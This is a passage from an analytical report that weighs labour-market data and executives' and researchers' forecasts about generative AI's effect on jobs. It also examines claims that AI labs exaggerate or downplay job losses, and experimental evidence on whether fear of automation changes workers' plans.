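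Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum reached a different conclusion about US firms in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They used CVs and job advertisements, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for generative-AI skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the study found fewer people entering junior roles. Humlum and Vestergaard question this definition of an adopter, because a firm can give everyone a chatbot without recruiting an AI specialist. Both results could be right if firms that recruit specialists are making deeper changes than firms that merely encourage chatbot use. For example, building an AI system to process loans might reduce a bank's need for trainees more than having trainees tidy up their emails with ChatGPT would.

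ADP's records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues couldn't match firms to their use of AI and compared states instead. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19%. The decline was smallest in the states that use Claude least. Employment fell by 21% in the West and 7% in the South. The pattern is consistent with AI being responsible, but much of the technology industry is also in the West, so these figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of the industry's own troubles.

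### The rest of the labour market

Other researchers have looked for AI's effects across the whole American workforce and found very little. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. The researchers reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix had been broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

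This doesn't contradict the payroll study, which also found no widespread loss of jobs. The occupational mix can't show a change in who does a job. If a company stops hiring junior programmers and hires the same number of experienced ones instead, programmers' share of the workforce stays the same.

The number of jobs involved is also small. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of its ADP sample in November 2022. About 57% of workers that age were in the two most exposed fifths. A gap of 21 percentage points in that group's growth equals about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample, built up over more than three and a half years. A loss of that size is serious for people trying to start a career, but it would be hard to find in national totals and is consistent with Ng's view that AI has eliminated few jobs so far.

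National surveys also suggest the gap may be smaller outside ADP's client list, which has a higher share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Among ADP's clients, employment of young workers grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the difference was only 2 points and could have been due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the government survey shows employment of young people growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones.

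That would fit Hinton's belief that health care can absorb any amount of extra efficiency, although the category also includes schools and government offices. But the Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey, and without the weights the advantage of exposed jobs in this sector is 13 points smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point to similar patterns by age and industry in another set of government records, which Tucker analysed at the Census Bureau.

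ADP's balanced sample also leaves out new firms, which created most of the new jobs when computers spread. The gap looks similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few clients with under ten employees. If beginners are finding work at tiny start-ups, these records won't include those jobs.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a monthly government survey to examine how new graduates fared in June, July and August 2026. The graduates' unemployment rate didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

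However, a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by what they studied. For those from the subjects most exposed to AI, employment just after university fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. If, for example, one graduate in five studied such a subject, that 5-point fall would lower employment among all graduates by just 1 point, which a general survey could easily miss. The drop in earnings would not appear in an unemployment rate.

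### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

The largest recent estimate of missing jobs comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies data on jobs and skills, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. As Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers projected the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present. On that path, the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the roughly 31.9 million it has. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote, because employers never hired them.

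The estimate is sensitive to the assumed growth path. The shortfall is 4.5% of the expected total after nearly seven years, so a slowdown of about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, whatever its cause, would produce the whole gap. A trend line based on data up to 2019 doesn't show when the slowdown began, and AI can't have caused it if it began before firms were using AI.

Whatever trend line is used, the United States has about 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs than it had in April 2023. Employers outside white-collar work have added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so a general shortage of workers or demand is an unlikely explanation. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The end of the boom can explain why white-collar employment fell from its 2023 level, but it is a weaker explanation for why employment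 is now below the trend projected from pre-pandemic data, unless firms cut back too far.

The report's most direct evidence on AI comes from job advertisements. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the wider economy the share hardly changed. This is consistent with the payroll study on which workers are affected, but the fall is modest. The Burning Glass Institute's subtitle for the report, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is more definite than the researchers' warning that AI may not fully explain the missing jobs. The rest of the subtitle is about AI also opening new routes between jobs.

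### Paralegals, call-centre staff and software engineers

Hinton said that paralegal work "is more or less disappearing". Buntz cites an official projection that paralegal employment will stay flat through 2034, but a forecast doesn't show how many paralegals have work today. Even an occupation with flat employment needs new workers to replace people who retire or leave for other work.

Hiring figures look worse for beginners in law. Karin Kimbrough, LinkedIn's chief economist, told a Hoover Institution audience in March 2026 that in some jobs people "just aren't being hired at all or barely being hired". Her examples were legal associates, copywriters and medical scribes. A legal associate can be a junior lawyer rather than a paralegal. But if law firms are keeping experienced staff and hiring few newcomers, Hinton may have noticed a real change and greatly overstated it.

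Her third example is medical scribes, who take notes for doctors. AI scribes now do the same work. Hinton may be right that more efficient doctors will treat more patients, but that won't help a scribe whose only task has been automated.

For call-centre staff, the payroll data contradict the simplest version of Hinton's argument. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that customer-service employment has fallen noticeably since November 2022 among people aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, but has grown in all the older groups. If demand for calls were fixed and AI made everyone more productive, we would expect older staff to lose jobs too. Perhaps employers are keeping staff who can handle difficult calls, as the Hangzhou firm does. The data cover firms that stayed in business throughout, and employment at those firms has grown faster than the national total, so customer-service work may be doing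 worse elsewhere.

Employment among software engineers followed much the same pattern. It fell sharply for the youngest, fell modestly for the next age groups and grew for older developers. Ng's complaint that "we cannot find enough skilled engineers" is compatible with this if "skilled" means experienced. Kimbrough's figures support him on engineers with AI experience. She said LinkedIn had 1.3 million jobs of a kind that did not exist three or four years earlier, nearly all of them related to AI, while fewer than 1% of its members had technical experience with AI.

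Base pay for software developers aged 22 to 25 rose somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference narrowed later. That could mean good young programmers were scarce, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that it could also happen if firms mainly stopped hiring the lower-paid ones, which would raise the average without anyone getting a pay rise. Ng's firms may well struggle to fill senior posts even while new computer science graduates can't easily find work.

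By contrast, employment has grown faster for young home health aides, who look after sick and elderly people where they live, than for older ones. This growth shows that some of the jobs for young people are in home care. It isn't evidence of whether AI makes people buy more health care, because most of the aides' work is physical or personal and AI can do little of it.

### Are jobs more numerous and more secure?

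According to SAMAA TV, the panel said that jobs have become more secure and more numerous since generative AI spread. The United States has lost 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023 but gained 4.4 million others, a net increase of 3.7 million. The labour market also improved during the autumn of 2026. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, judged that the data looked stronger than two or three months before, though slightly weaker than in September.

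There are more jobs, but the growth has come from outside the white-collar occupations where people use AI most, so it is hard to credit AI for it. Industries also gain and lose workers for reasons that have little to do with AI. In Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), published with the November employment figures, the commentator Wolf Richter attributes the long-run changes to automation, computers and the internet, and adds "now maybe AI".

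In ADP's records, people have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and new claims for unemployment benefits recently reached their lowest level since 1969. Someone with a job is therefore less likely to lose it. But the departures ADP records include resignations, and workers resign less when they doubt they could find another job. Hiring has also fallen, so a person who does lose a job may wait longer for the next one.

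People who don't yet have a job gain nothing from this kind of security. In the ADP sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2% lower in June 2026 than when ChatGPT appeared, while every older age group had grown, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5% for young men. Young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in occupations with little exposure to AI, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks AI contributes to the gap mainly because more young women work in exposed occupations.

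## Forecasts of job loss and the interests behind them

Employment records can't show whether people are right to worry, because much of the worry is about jobs that AI has not taken yet. That worry is excessive only if the forecasts behind it are wrong. Nobody can prove a forecast wrong unless it includes an outcome and a date, and several of the best-known forecasts about AI and jobs lack one or both.

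### Executives who changed their tone

The most quoted warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. On 28 May 2025, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs, and that unemployment could reach 10–20%, within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. Strictly, because he said "could", he won't have been wrong if neither happens by then, but he also said most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen", which sounds more like a prediction.

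Unemployment and job losses are still far from the levels Amodei forecast. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. ADP's payroll records show an 11% fall in young people's employment in occupations highly exposed to AI, which gives a rough idea of the change in entry-level office work. That employment would have to fall more than three times as fast as it has so far to reach half its November 2022 level by May 2030. But Amodei expected a sudden change. He told Axios that companies would move from using AI to help workers towards using it to do their jobs in "as little as a couple of years or less".

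Amodei's tone has since shifted. On 5 May 2026 he appealed to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people will do the other 10%, which will grow to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. Under the elasticity rule, that keeps everyone employed only if customers buy about ten times as much. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, points out that this weakens his argument, because markets and workers need time to adjust.

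A month later, Amodei sounded more worried again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called "significant enduring job loss" a "decent possibility", but gave no figure or date. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), published the same month, says the company cannot tell how much displacement to expect.

Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, is calmer. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, though he agreed that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened. Unemployment had not worsened more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. He doesn't expect US unemployment to be noticeably higher in July 2027, "at least not because of AI". This forecast can be checked on that date, but if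 unemployment has risen, economists will argue about the cause. McCrory and Amodei could both be right if unemployment stays low through July 2027 and then jumps.

Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a bank's conference in Sydney on 26 May that he had wrongly expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He now thinks a "human part" of work is irreplaceable. As an example, he said he had let AI answer his messages, then went back to answering some himself because people care whom they are dealing with. This is weak evidence about entry-level jobs, and he cited no employment figures. He also said the risk he had warned about "still may" materialise.

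In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said that "probably in 2025" his company and others would have AI that could work as a mid-level engineer. Coding agents were in everyday use within months, but he was probably too early, because AI that capable should have saved developers far more time than METR measured with late-2025 agents.

### Hinton and Ng outside the keynote

Hinton's predictions are blunter than Amodei's and harder to check, because he gave no unemployment rate or year. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits", according to Fortune. He blamed capitalism, not AI. He repeated the forecast of mass unemployment that December, but *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025) also reports his caveat that nobody knows what will happen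 in ten years.

Hinton seems not to have changed his mind since the keynote, although the evidence is poor. *'Godfather of AI' says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026) appeared 11 days after the session, but it has the same forecast and caveat as the earlier December article and looks like a reissue. A Sina Finance article of 1 December 2026, which is labelled as AI-written, reports that Hinton called mass unemployment an unintended result of AI companies' pursuit of huge profits. He may have learned to avoid putting dates on his forecasts from his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts that advice with today's staff shortages in medical imaging.

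Ng's prediction is just as hard to check, because he gave no number or date. In *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse*, published in his company's newsletter, The Batch, on 8 May 2026, he predicted an "AI jobapalooza" instead, with many more good jobs in AI engineering, and said he was optimistic about the job market as a whole. The prediction about AI engineers could come true even if total employment falls, because they are a small part of the workforce.

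Ng also wrote that current trends "strongly suggest" AI creates vastly more jobs than it destroys, citing mainly the strong hiring of software engineers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) supports him on the demand for engineers, reporting that software engineering openings on the recruitment site Indeed had risen by over 18% in a year while all openings fell by 4.3%. But openings don't show who gets hired, and ADP's records show employment falling sharply among the youngest software engineers. Growth in one occupation also doesn't show how AI is affecting the rest of the economy.

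### Economists and forecasting panels

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, issued a joint statement on 13 July 2026, three weeks before the keynote. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study; Ajay Agrawal; Tom Cunningham of METR; and Korinek, who later spoke at Ai4. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

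The statement is more cautious than its title. According to the full text in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". This "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, with risks "including large-scale job displacement" and benefits such as higher living standards. Because the claims are limited to "may" and "could", nothing that happens by 2036 could prove them wrong. The statement calls for preparation, and someone who puts the chance of mass job loss at one in ten could sign it.

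John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that the signatories want policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine's development. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that developers already have a direction, because they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly everything people can. He said this pursuit amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work.

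Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. A month before the statement, The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists. Half expected no net change, five expected a net loss and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which relays a report from the newsletter Platformer.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. People often use its spring 2026 survey, published in June, to judge how soon AI will take over office work, but the survey covered what AI will be able to do, not job losses. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel had to imagine AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an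 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI exists before 2100. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one in four chance of it arriving by 2039.

Multiplying those figures gives a rough probability of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Hinton told the Ai4 audience that AI would be smarter than people at everything within 20 years, and probably sooner. The panel thinks this outcome is less likely than not. But a 20% chance by 2039 is also hard to reconcile with Ng's view that AI has no plausible way to close the context gap for many decades.

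The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will improve. It also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. However, the panel's definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person doing the same work. Employers would have little reason to replace anyone at that price, so job losses could come well after the date the panel gives.

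*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), also from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the predictions of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected much better AI by 2030, but only a small decline, in line with demographic change, in the share of adults who work or are looking for work (the labour force participation rate). If AI improves rapidly and surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expect participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14% chance.

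Amodei's warning looks extreme beside these figures mainly because of its timing. If 62% of adults are in the labour force, raising unemployment from 4.2% to 10% would put about another 3.6% of all adults out of work, and raising it to 20% would put nearly another 10% out of work. The experts' rapid scenario implies that AI would leave about 3.5% of adults without work. The lower end of Amodei's range is therefore about as bad as that scenario, but he thought it could happen 20 years earlier.

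The experts disagreed mostly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Better AI alone may therefore not bring their forecasts closer together.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment at 10–20% | May 2030 | Undecided, but far off so far |
| Altman, before May 2026: AI would hit entry-level office jobs harder | None | Wrong so far, by his own account |
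| Hinton, September 2025: massive unemployment and much higher profits | None | Impossible to score |
| Ng, May 2026: an "AI jobapalooza" | None | Impossible to score |
| McCrory, July 2026: no noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | Undecided |
| Median economist, winter 2025–26: participation close to its past trend | 2030 | Undecided |

### Do labs spread fear to restrict open models?

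At Ai4, Ng attributed the alarming forecasts to the interests of the companies that make them. According to Buntz, he said that leading labs spread fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models", meaning AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He said that companies that had warned of extinction or mass job loss were now lobbying to keep AI closed. A company that charges for access to its model loses customers if a free one is nearly as good, and a law that made publishing models illegal or too risky would remove that competition.

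Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has made a similar accusation. He joked in 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it". In September 2026 he said AI leaders who tell doomsday stories "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if frightened governments slowed AI down.

Anthropic's published proposals on jobs give Ng's charge little support. In his June essay, Amodei suggests insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and grants for training. If job losses are large and permanent, he would consider a universal basic income, funded partly by taxing "relevant companies". In 2025 he floated a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue from each use of an AI model, adding, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest." None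 of these measures would stop anyone from publishing an open-weight model, and some would cost Anthropic money.

The charge is stronger for catastrophic risks. Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release. He would also require developers to protect their models' weights, the trained parameters that open-weight developers publish. His proposals don't mention open-weight models, but no one can reverse a release after thousands of people have downloaded the model, and a developer can't protect weights it has published. Unless lawmakers made an exception, rules like these could effectively ban open release of the most powerful models, but not of smaller ones.

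Ng may therefore be right about the effect of such laws but wrong about the motive. Amodei could sincerely believe that publishing powerful models is dangerous and also profit from a ban. Anthropic plans to spend substantial money promoting its proposals, so its lobbying deserves scrutiny. American lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but don't have to include which side it took, so letters to legislators and draft amendments would be more informative. Ng's explanation would be much more plausible if Anthropic supported a bill's safety tests but opposed, without a good safety argument, a provision protecting the right to publish any model that passed them.

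Ng gave a simpler explanation in his May letter, one that doesn't depend on laws. Business software typically costs $100 to $1,000 per user a year, he wrote, but if AI can replace an employee who earns $100,000, or make her 50% more productive, a price of $10,000 starts to look reasonable. A lab that talks about replacing workers encourages customers to compare its price with a salary rather than with the price of other software. This motive fits warnings about jobs better than a campaign against open models does.

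Amodei has answered the accusation of hype twice, but neither answer disproves it. In 2025 he said sceptics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" In June 2026 he rejected the idea that AI merely needs "better marketing" and argued that people worry because they correctly see real risks. Hinton had a better answer when Ng made a similar charge about extinction warnings in 2023. He replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by large technology companies. His departure is good evidence that he was not protecting Google's business, but it doesn't show why the companies themselves issue warnings.

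### Opposite motives for the same companies

SAMAA TV quotes Hinton as saying that AI companies have a vested interest in playing down unemployment. Buntz reports that Hinton compared the AI industry with tobacco companies, which also didn't want to be regulated. Hinton said the industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation works like a car's brakes, whereas he thinks it works like the steering wheel.

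Ng and Hinton attribute opposite motives to the same companies, but both motives could be real, because the companies speak to different audiences. In November 2025 Hinton argued that technology giants can't profit from their huge investments in AI unless it replaces human labour (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). If so, a company has reason to promise investors and customers that AI will replace workers while telling workers and voters that it won't.

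Neither motive explains why leading labs contradict each other in public. The same week Altman said a jobs apocalypse was unlikely, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic both make most of their money from closed models, so both would gain from laws against open ones, and both face voters worried about their jobs. Their leaders may disagree, or each may think a different message suits the company.

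The timing of the softer statements fits Hinton's account somewhat better. By the spring of 2026 the public was growing more hostile to the AI industry, according to CTV News' *AI chiefs walk back job apocalypse warnings*, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. An economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it was "simply bad business" to claim that a company's great new product would destroy the economy, according to Tech Brew. Axios wrote in 2025 that other leading AI executives privately shared Amodei's concern, which one wouldn't expect if they were exaggerating it to influence lawmakers. But they spoke anonymously, and Axios didn't say how many there were.

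There are also innocent reasons for a change of tone. Altman could see that national unemployment had stayed low. Chief executives in general had also become less likely to expect job cuts. The share who thought AI would reduce their headcount fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 24% that December, according to figures from the consultancy EY-Parthenon cited by Tech Brew. Most of them don't sell AI, so an AI company's interest in calming the public can't explain why they changed their minds. That interest also doesn't explain why Amodei went back in June to warning of lasting job losses.

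Better evidence would come from comparing what one company tells different people in the same month. If OpenAI sells shares, it will have to describe its business and risks to investors, who can sue over misleading statements. If it said in its prospectus that it was counting on customers to replace staff, while Altman was telling the public not to worry, that would support Hinton. Internal forecasts would be even more revealing, especially if they differed greatly from what executives say in public.

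The two accounts also predict different responses to new laws. If labs warn about job losses to get open-weight models restricted, they should warn less once lawmakers settle that question. If they play down job losses to avoid regulation, they should become more reassuring when lawmakers propose to tax AI companies for the jobs their products replace. Amodei has said he would accept such a tax, so his company's response to an actual bill would be a good test of both men's suspicions.

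## Whether fear itself does damage

A forecast of mass job loss can reduce employment even if it turns out to be wrong, because people may act on it. Medical students who expect AI to read X-rays may avoid radiology and leave hospitals short of radiologists. A bookkeeper who expects to lose her job may see no point in learning new software. A manager who expects AI to do a job next year may leave it unfilled this year. Legislators may ban useful technology because their voters are frightened.

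Fear does damage only if it changes what people do and the change leaves someone worse off. If fear leads a student to avoid a shrinking occupation, it has helped her. Most experiments on the subject record only what people intend to do, so they can't show whether anyone ended up worse off.

### How many people are worried

Gallup regularly asks American workers how likely they are to lose their job within five years to new technology, automation, robots or AI. In February 2026, 18% said it was very or somewhat likely, Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Among workers whose employer had adopted AI, 23% did. Worry has grown slowly, since the overall share was 14% in 2023 and 15% in each of the next two surveys, according to Buntz. Most of these workers aren't sure they will lose their job. In most of Gallup's surveys, only 3% to 4% of workers think it very likely,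 Makridis writes in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*.

Polls find much more worry about other people's jobs than about respondents' own, so a headline about fear of AI can refer to a tenth of workers or to most of the population. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of American workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later, but 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers to their industry. *Over half of Americans fear AI job loss as public anxiety rises* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, in which 53% feared that someone in their household could lose a job to AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

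Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20%, pulled up by a minority who gave very high estimates. Many put their risk below 5%, including 53% of those who don't use AI at work and 40% of those who do.

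If the average were right, one worker in five would lose a job to AI by about the spring of 2028. In the YouGov survey that Dixon commissioned, about 3% of employed people said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. The feared losses would therefore have to come about 12 times as fast as the reported losses.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Radiology looks like a good test of whether fear does damage, because a famous researcher gave definite career advice and ten years have passed. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In late 2024, a few weeks after winning the Nobel Prize, he recalled predicting that "we wouldn't need radiologists anymore" in five years. According to the transcript in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, he added that he had been talking about reading scans, might have said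 "five years, maybe ten", and had been off by a factor of two or possibly three.

By July 2025 he had settled on about three, in an interview that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) transcribes. He said he was wrong partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. He also said he had never meant that radiologists would have no work advising patients on treatment.

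Hinton has therefore admitted he was wrong about the timing, but not about where radiology is heading. Multiplying five years by two or three gives a date between 2026 and 2031. But in the 2024 talk he also said that AI would be reading almost all scans, with a doctor checking them, "in maybe ten years from now", or about 2034. That is 18 years after the original forecast, nearly four times as long as the five years, or nearly twice as long as he forecast if he did say ten years.

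The advice could have been wrong even if the forecast had been right. Hinton's forecast was about one task, reading scans, but the number of radiologists a hospital needs also depends on their other work, how long it takes to check the AI's readings, and how many more scans doctors order once reading them is cheap.

Jones contrasted Hinton's advice with the current staff shortages in medical imaging, but the shortages don't show that the advice scared students away. Suppose a country has 100 training places in radiology and 150 applicants, and talk of AI puts 40 of them off. The remaining 110 still fill every place, and the country gets as many new radiologists as before, though perhaps not the best ones. Fear reduces the supply only if it leaves places empty or persuades governments and hospitals to pay for fewer of them. A shortage can also develop without any fear, if doctors order more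 scans each year than the available radiologists can read.

For the same reason, a survey in which medical students say AI has put them off radiology would be evidence that they are worried, but not that fewer of them became radiologists. To show that, researchers would need to find that radiology training places went unfilled after 2016, and more often than those in specialties that AI seemed less likely to affect. Without such a comparison, the shortage of radiologists shows that Hinton's advice would have done harm if hospitals had followed it, but not that fear of AI caused any of the shortage.

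### Discouraged students

Ng's evidence that fear harms young people came from two discouraged students, one of whom had asked him which university subject to choose. Buntz doesn't report that either of them gave anything up. In any period of rapid change, a sensible applicant would ask which subjects will stay useful. Students who write to a famous AI teacher are probably not typical, so these stories don't establish how many young people feel discouraged.

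Li objected to a different message, which was telling students, "AI can do this. Just use it." She said this leaves out the student's own agency. The message promotes AI, so if it destroys the wish to learn, enthusiasm for AI is as much to blame as fear of it. An AI company could do this damage without mentioning unemployment.

There is better evidence that young people as a group have become more pessimistic. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest rise of any age group. This fits Ng's concern about rhetoric, but young people may also have noticed that employers were hiring fewer of them in occupations exposed to AI.

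This makes it hard to interpret changes in what students study. If fewer people enrol in computer science, Ng might conclude that fear is driving talent away from a field he says is short of skilled engineers. But given how the youngest software engineers have fared, a student who chooses nursing over programming may have judged the job market correctly. Fear would have done damage if students abandoned a subject and employers later couldn't fill junior jobs in it. It is too early to know, because students who started a four-year degree in the autumn of 2025 won't graduate until 2029.

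People who warn about AI can also encourage others to study. In the July 2025 interview, Nicholas Thompson told Hinton that an AI professor had just advised his teenage son to pick a party school, since AI would probably wipe everyone out. Hinton recommended an education that makes you good at thinking, along with some mathematics and science. Minutes earlier, he had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within 20 years at about 20%, a figure he called a gut feeling.

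### Does worry stop people from training?

Worried workers differ from calm ones in many ways, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of worry. Some researchers have instead given a randomly chosen group new information about automation, then compared that group's plans with everyone else's.

In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) surveyed 3,012 employed Germans in the spring of 2022. They gave some respondents an estimate, from the research institute of Germany's employment agency, of the share of core tasks in their occupation that a computer or computer-controlled machine could do. Most respondents had underestimated this share, especially those in the most automatable occupations.

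The information made people slightly more worried about their working future and more willing to learn. In highly automatable occupations, workers who hadn't received it put their chance of taking further training at 37.6%. Those who had received it put that chance 4.6 percentage points higher, and their chance of retraining for a different career 5.2 points higher. In occupations that are harder to automate, the information made almost no difference.

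However, the informed workers asked for details of courses and funding no more often than the others did, although asking is much easier than taking a course. Worry can't remove the obstacles to training that people described to Lergetporer and colleagues: 45% named money, 45% a lack of support from their employer and 35% a lack of time.

In an American experiment, people who were told that their risk of losing their job to automation was higher than they had thought became no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. They did become more likely to say they would join a union. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) surveyed 4,284 people in the labour force and gave some of them an estimate of how likely workers in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation within ten years. The estimates were averages of other workers' guesses from 2020, though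 one group was told they came from expert economists.

The groups may have responded differently because one heard that machines can do many of their tasks, which is a reason to learn other tasks, while the other heard that they may lose their jobs, which is a reason to want protection. German workers can also get public subsidies for long courses, which makes training a more realistic plan.

Willingness to train didn't fall in either experiment, as it should have if Ng and Li are right that fear stops people learning. But both experiments took place before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, and both gave adults a single figure. A teenager who has heard for years that AI will outdo her at everything might react differently. *AI Survey France*, a registered experiment, includes a question on how likely people are to learn to use AI tools, which is closer to Ng's concern.

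*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) found, in an experiment in the United States and Germany, that giving people scientific information about automation's likely effects reduced their concerns. According to Lergetporer and colleagues, participants were told that automation had not reduced total employment, and this didn't change what they said they would do in the labour market. If calming people doesn't change their plans, fear may not have been holding them back much.

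### Does worry keep people away from AI?

More specifically, Ng worried that exaggerated predictions would discourage people from learning AI. In surveys, however, workers who use AI more are also more fearful about their jobs. Makridis found that workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who use it a few times a month or year. Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used AI for an extra ten hours a week estimated their own risk as 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people in the same broad occupation.

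Hartley and colleagues think people become afraid by seeing what AI can do. Workers with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming or designing technology, while those with below-average fear were more likely to use it for writing. A programmer who sees AI do her main task has more reason to worry than a manager who uses it to edit a memo.

But a British experiment casts doubt on this explanation. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had some of their 1,041 participants use generative AI. Using it didn't make them feel more at risk, and it made them more positive about the technology. One session is very different from months of use at work, so both findings could be right. Fear may also lead people to use AI more, because they want to keep up.

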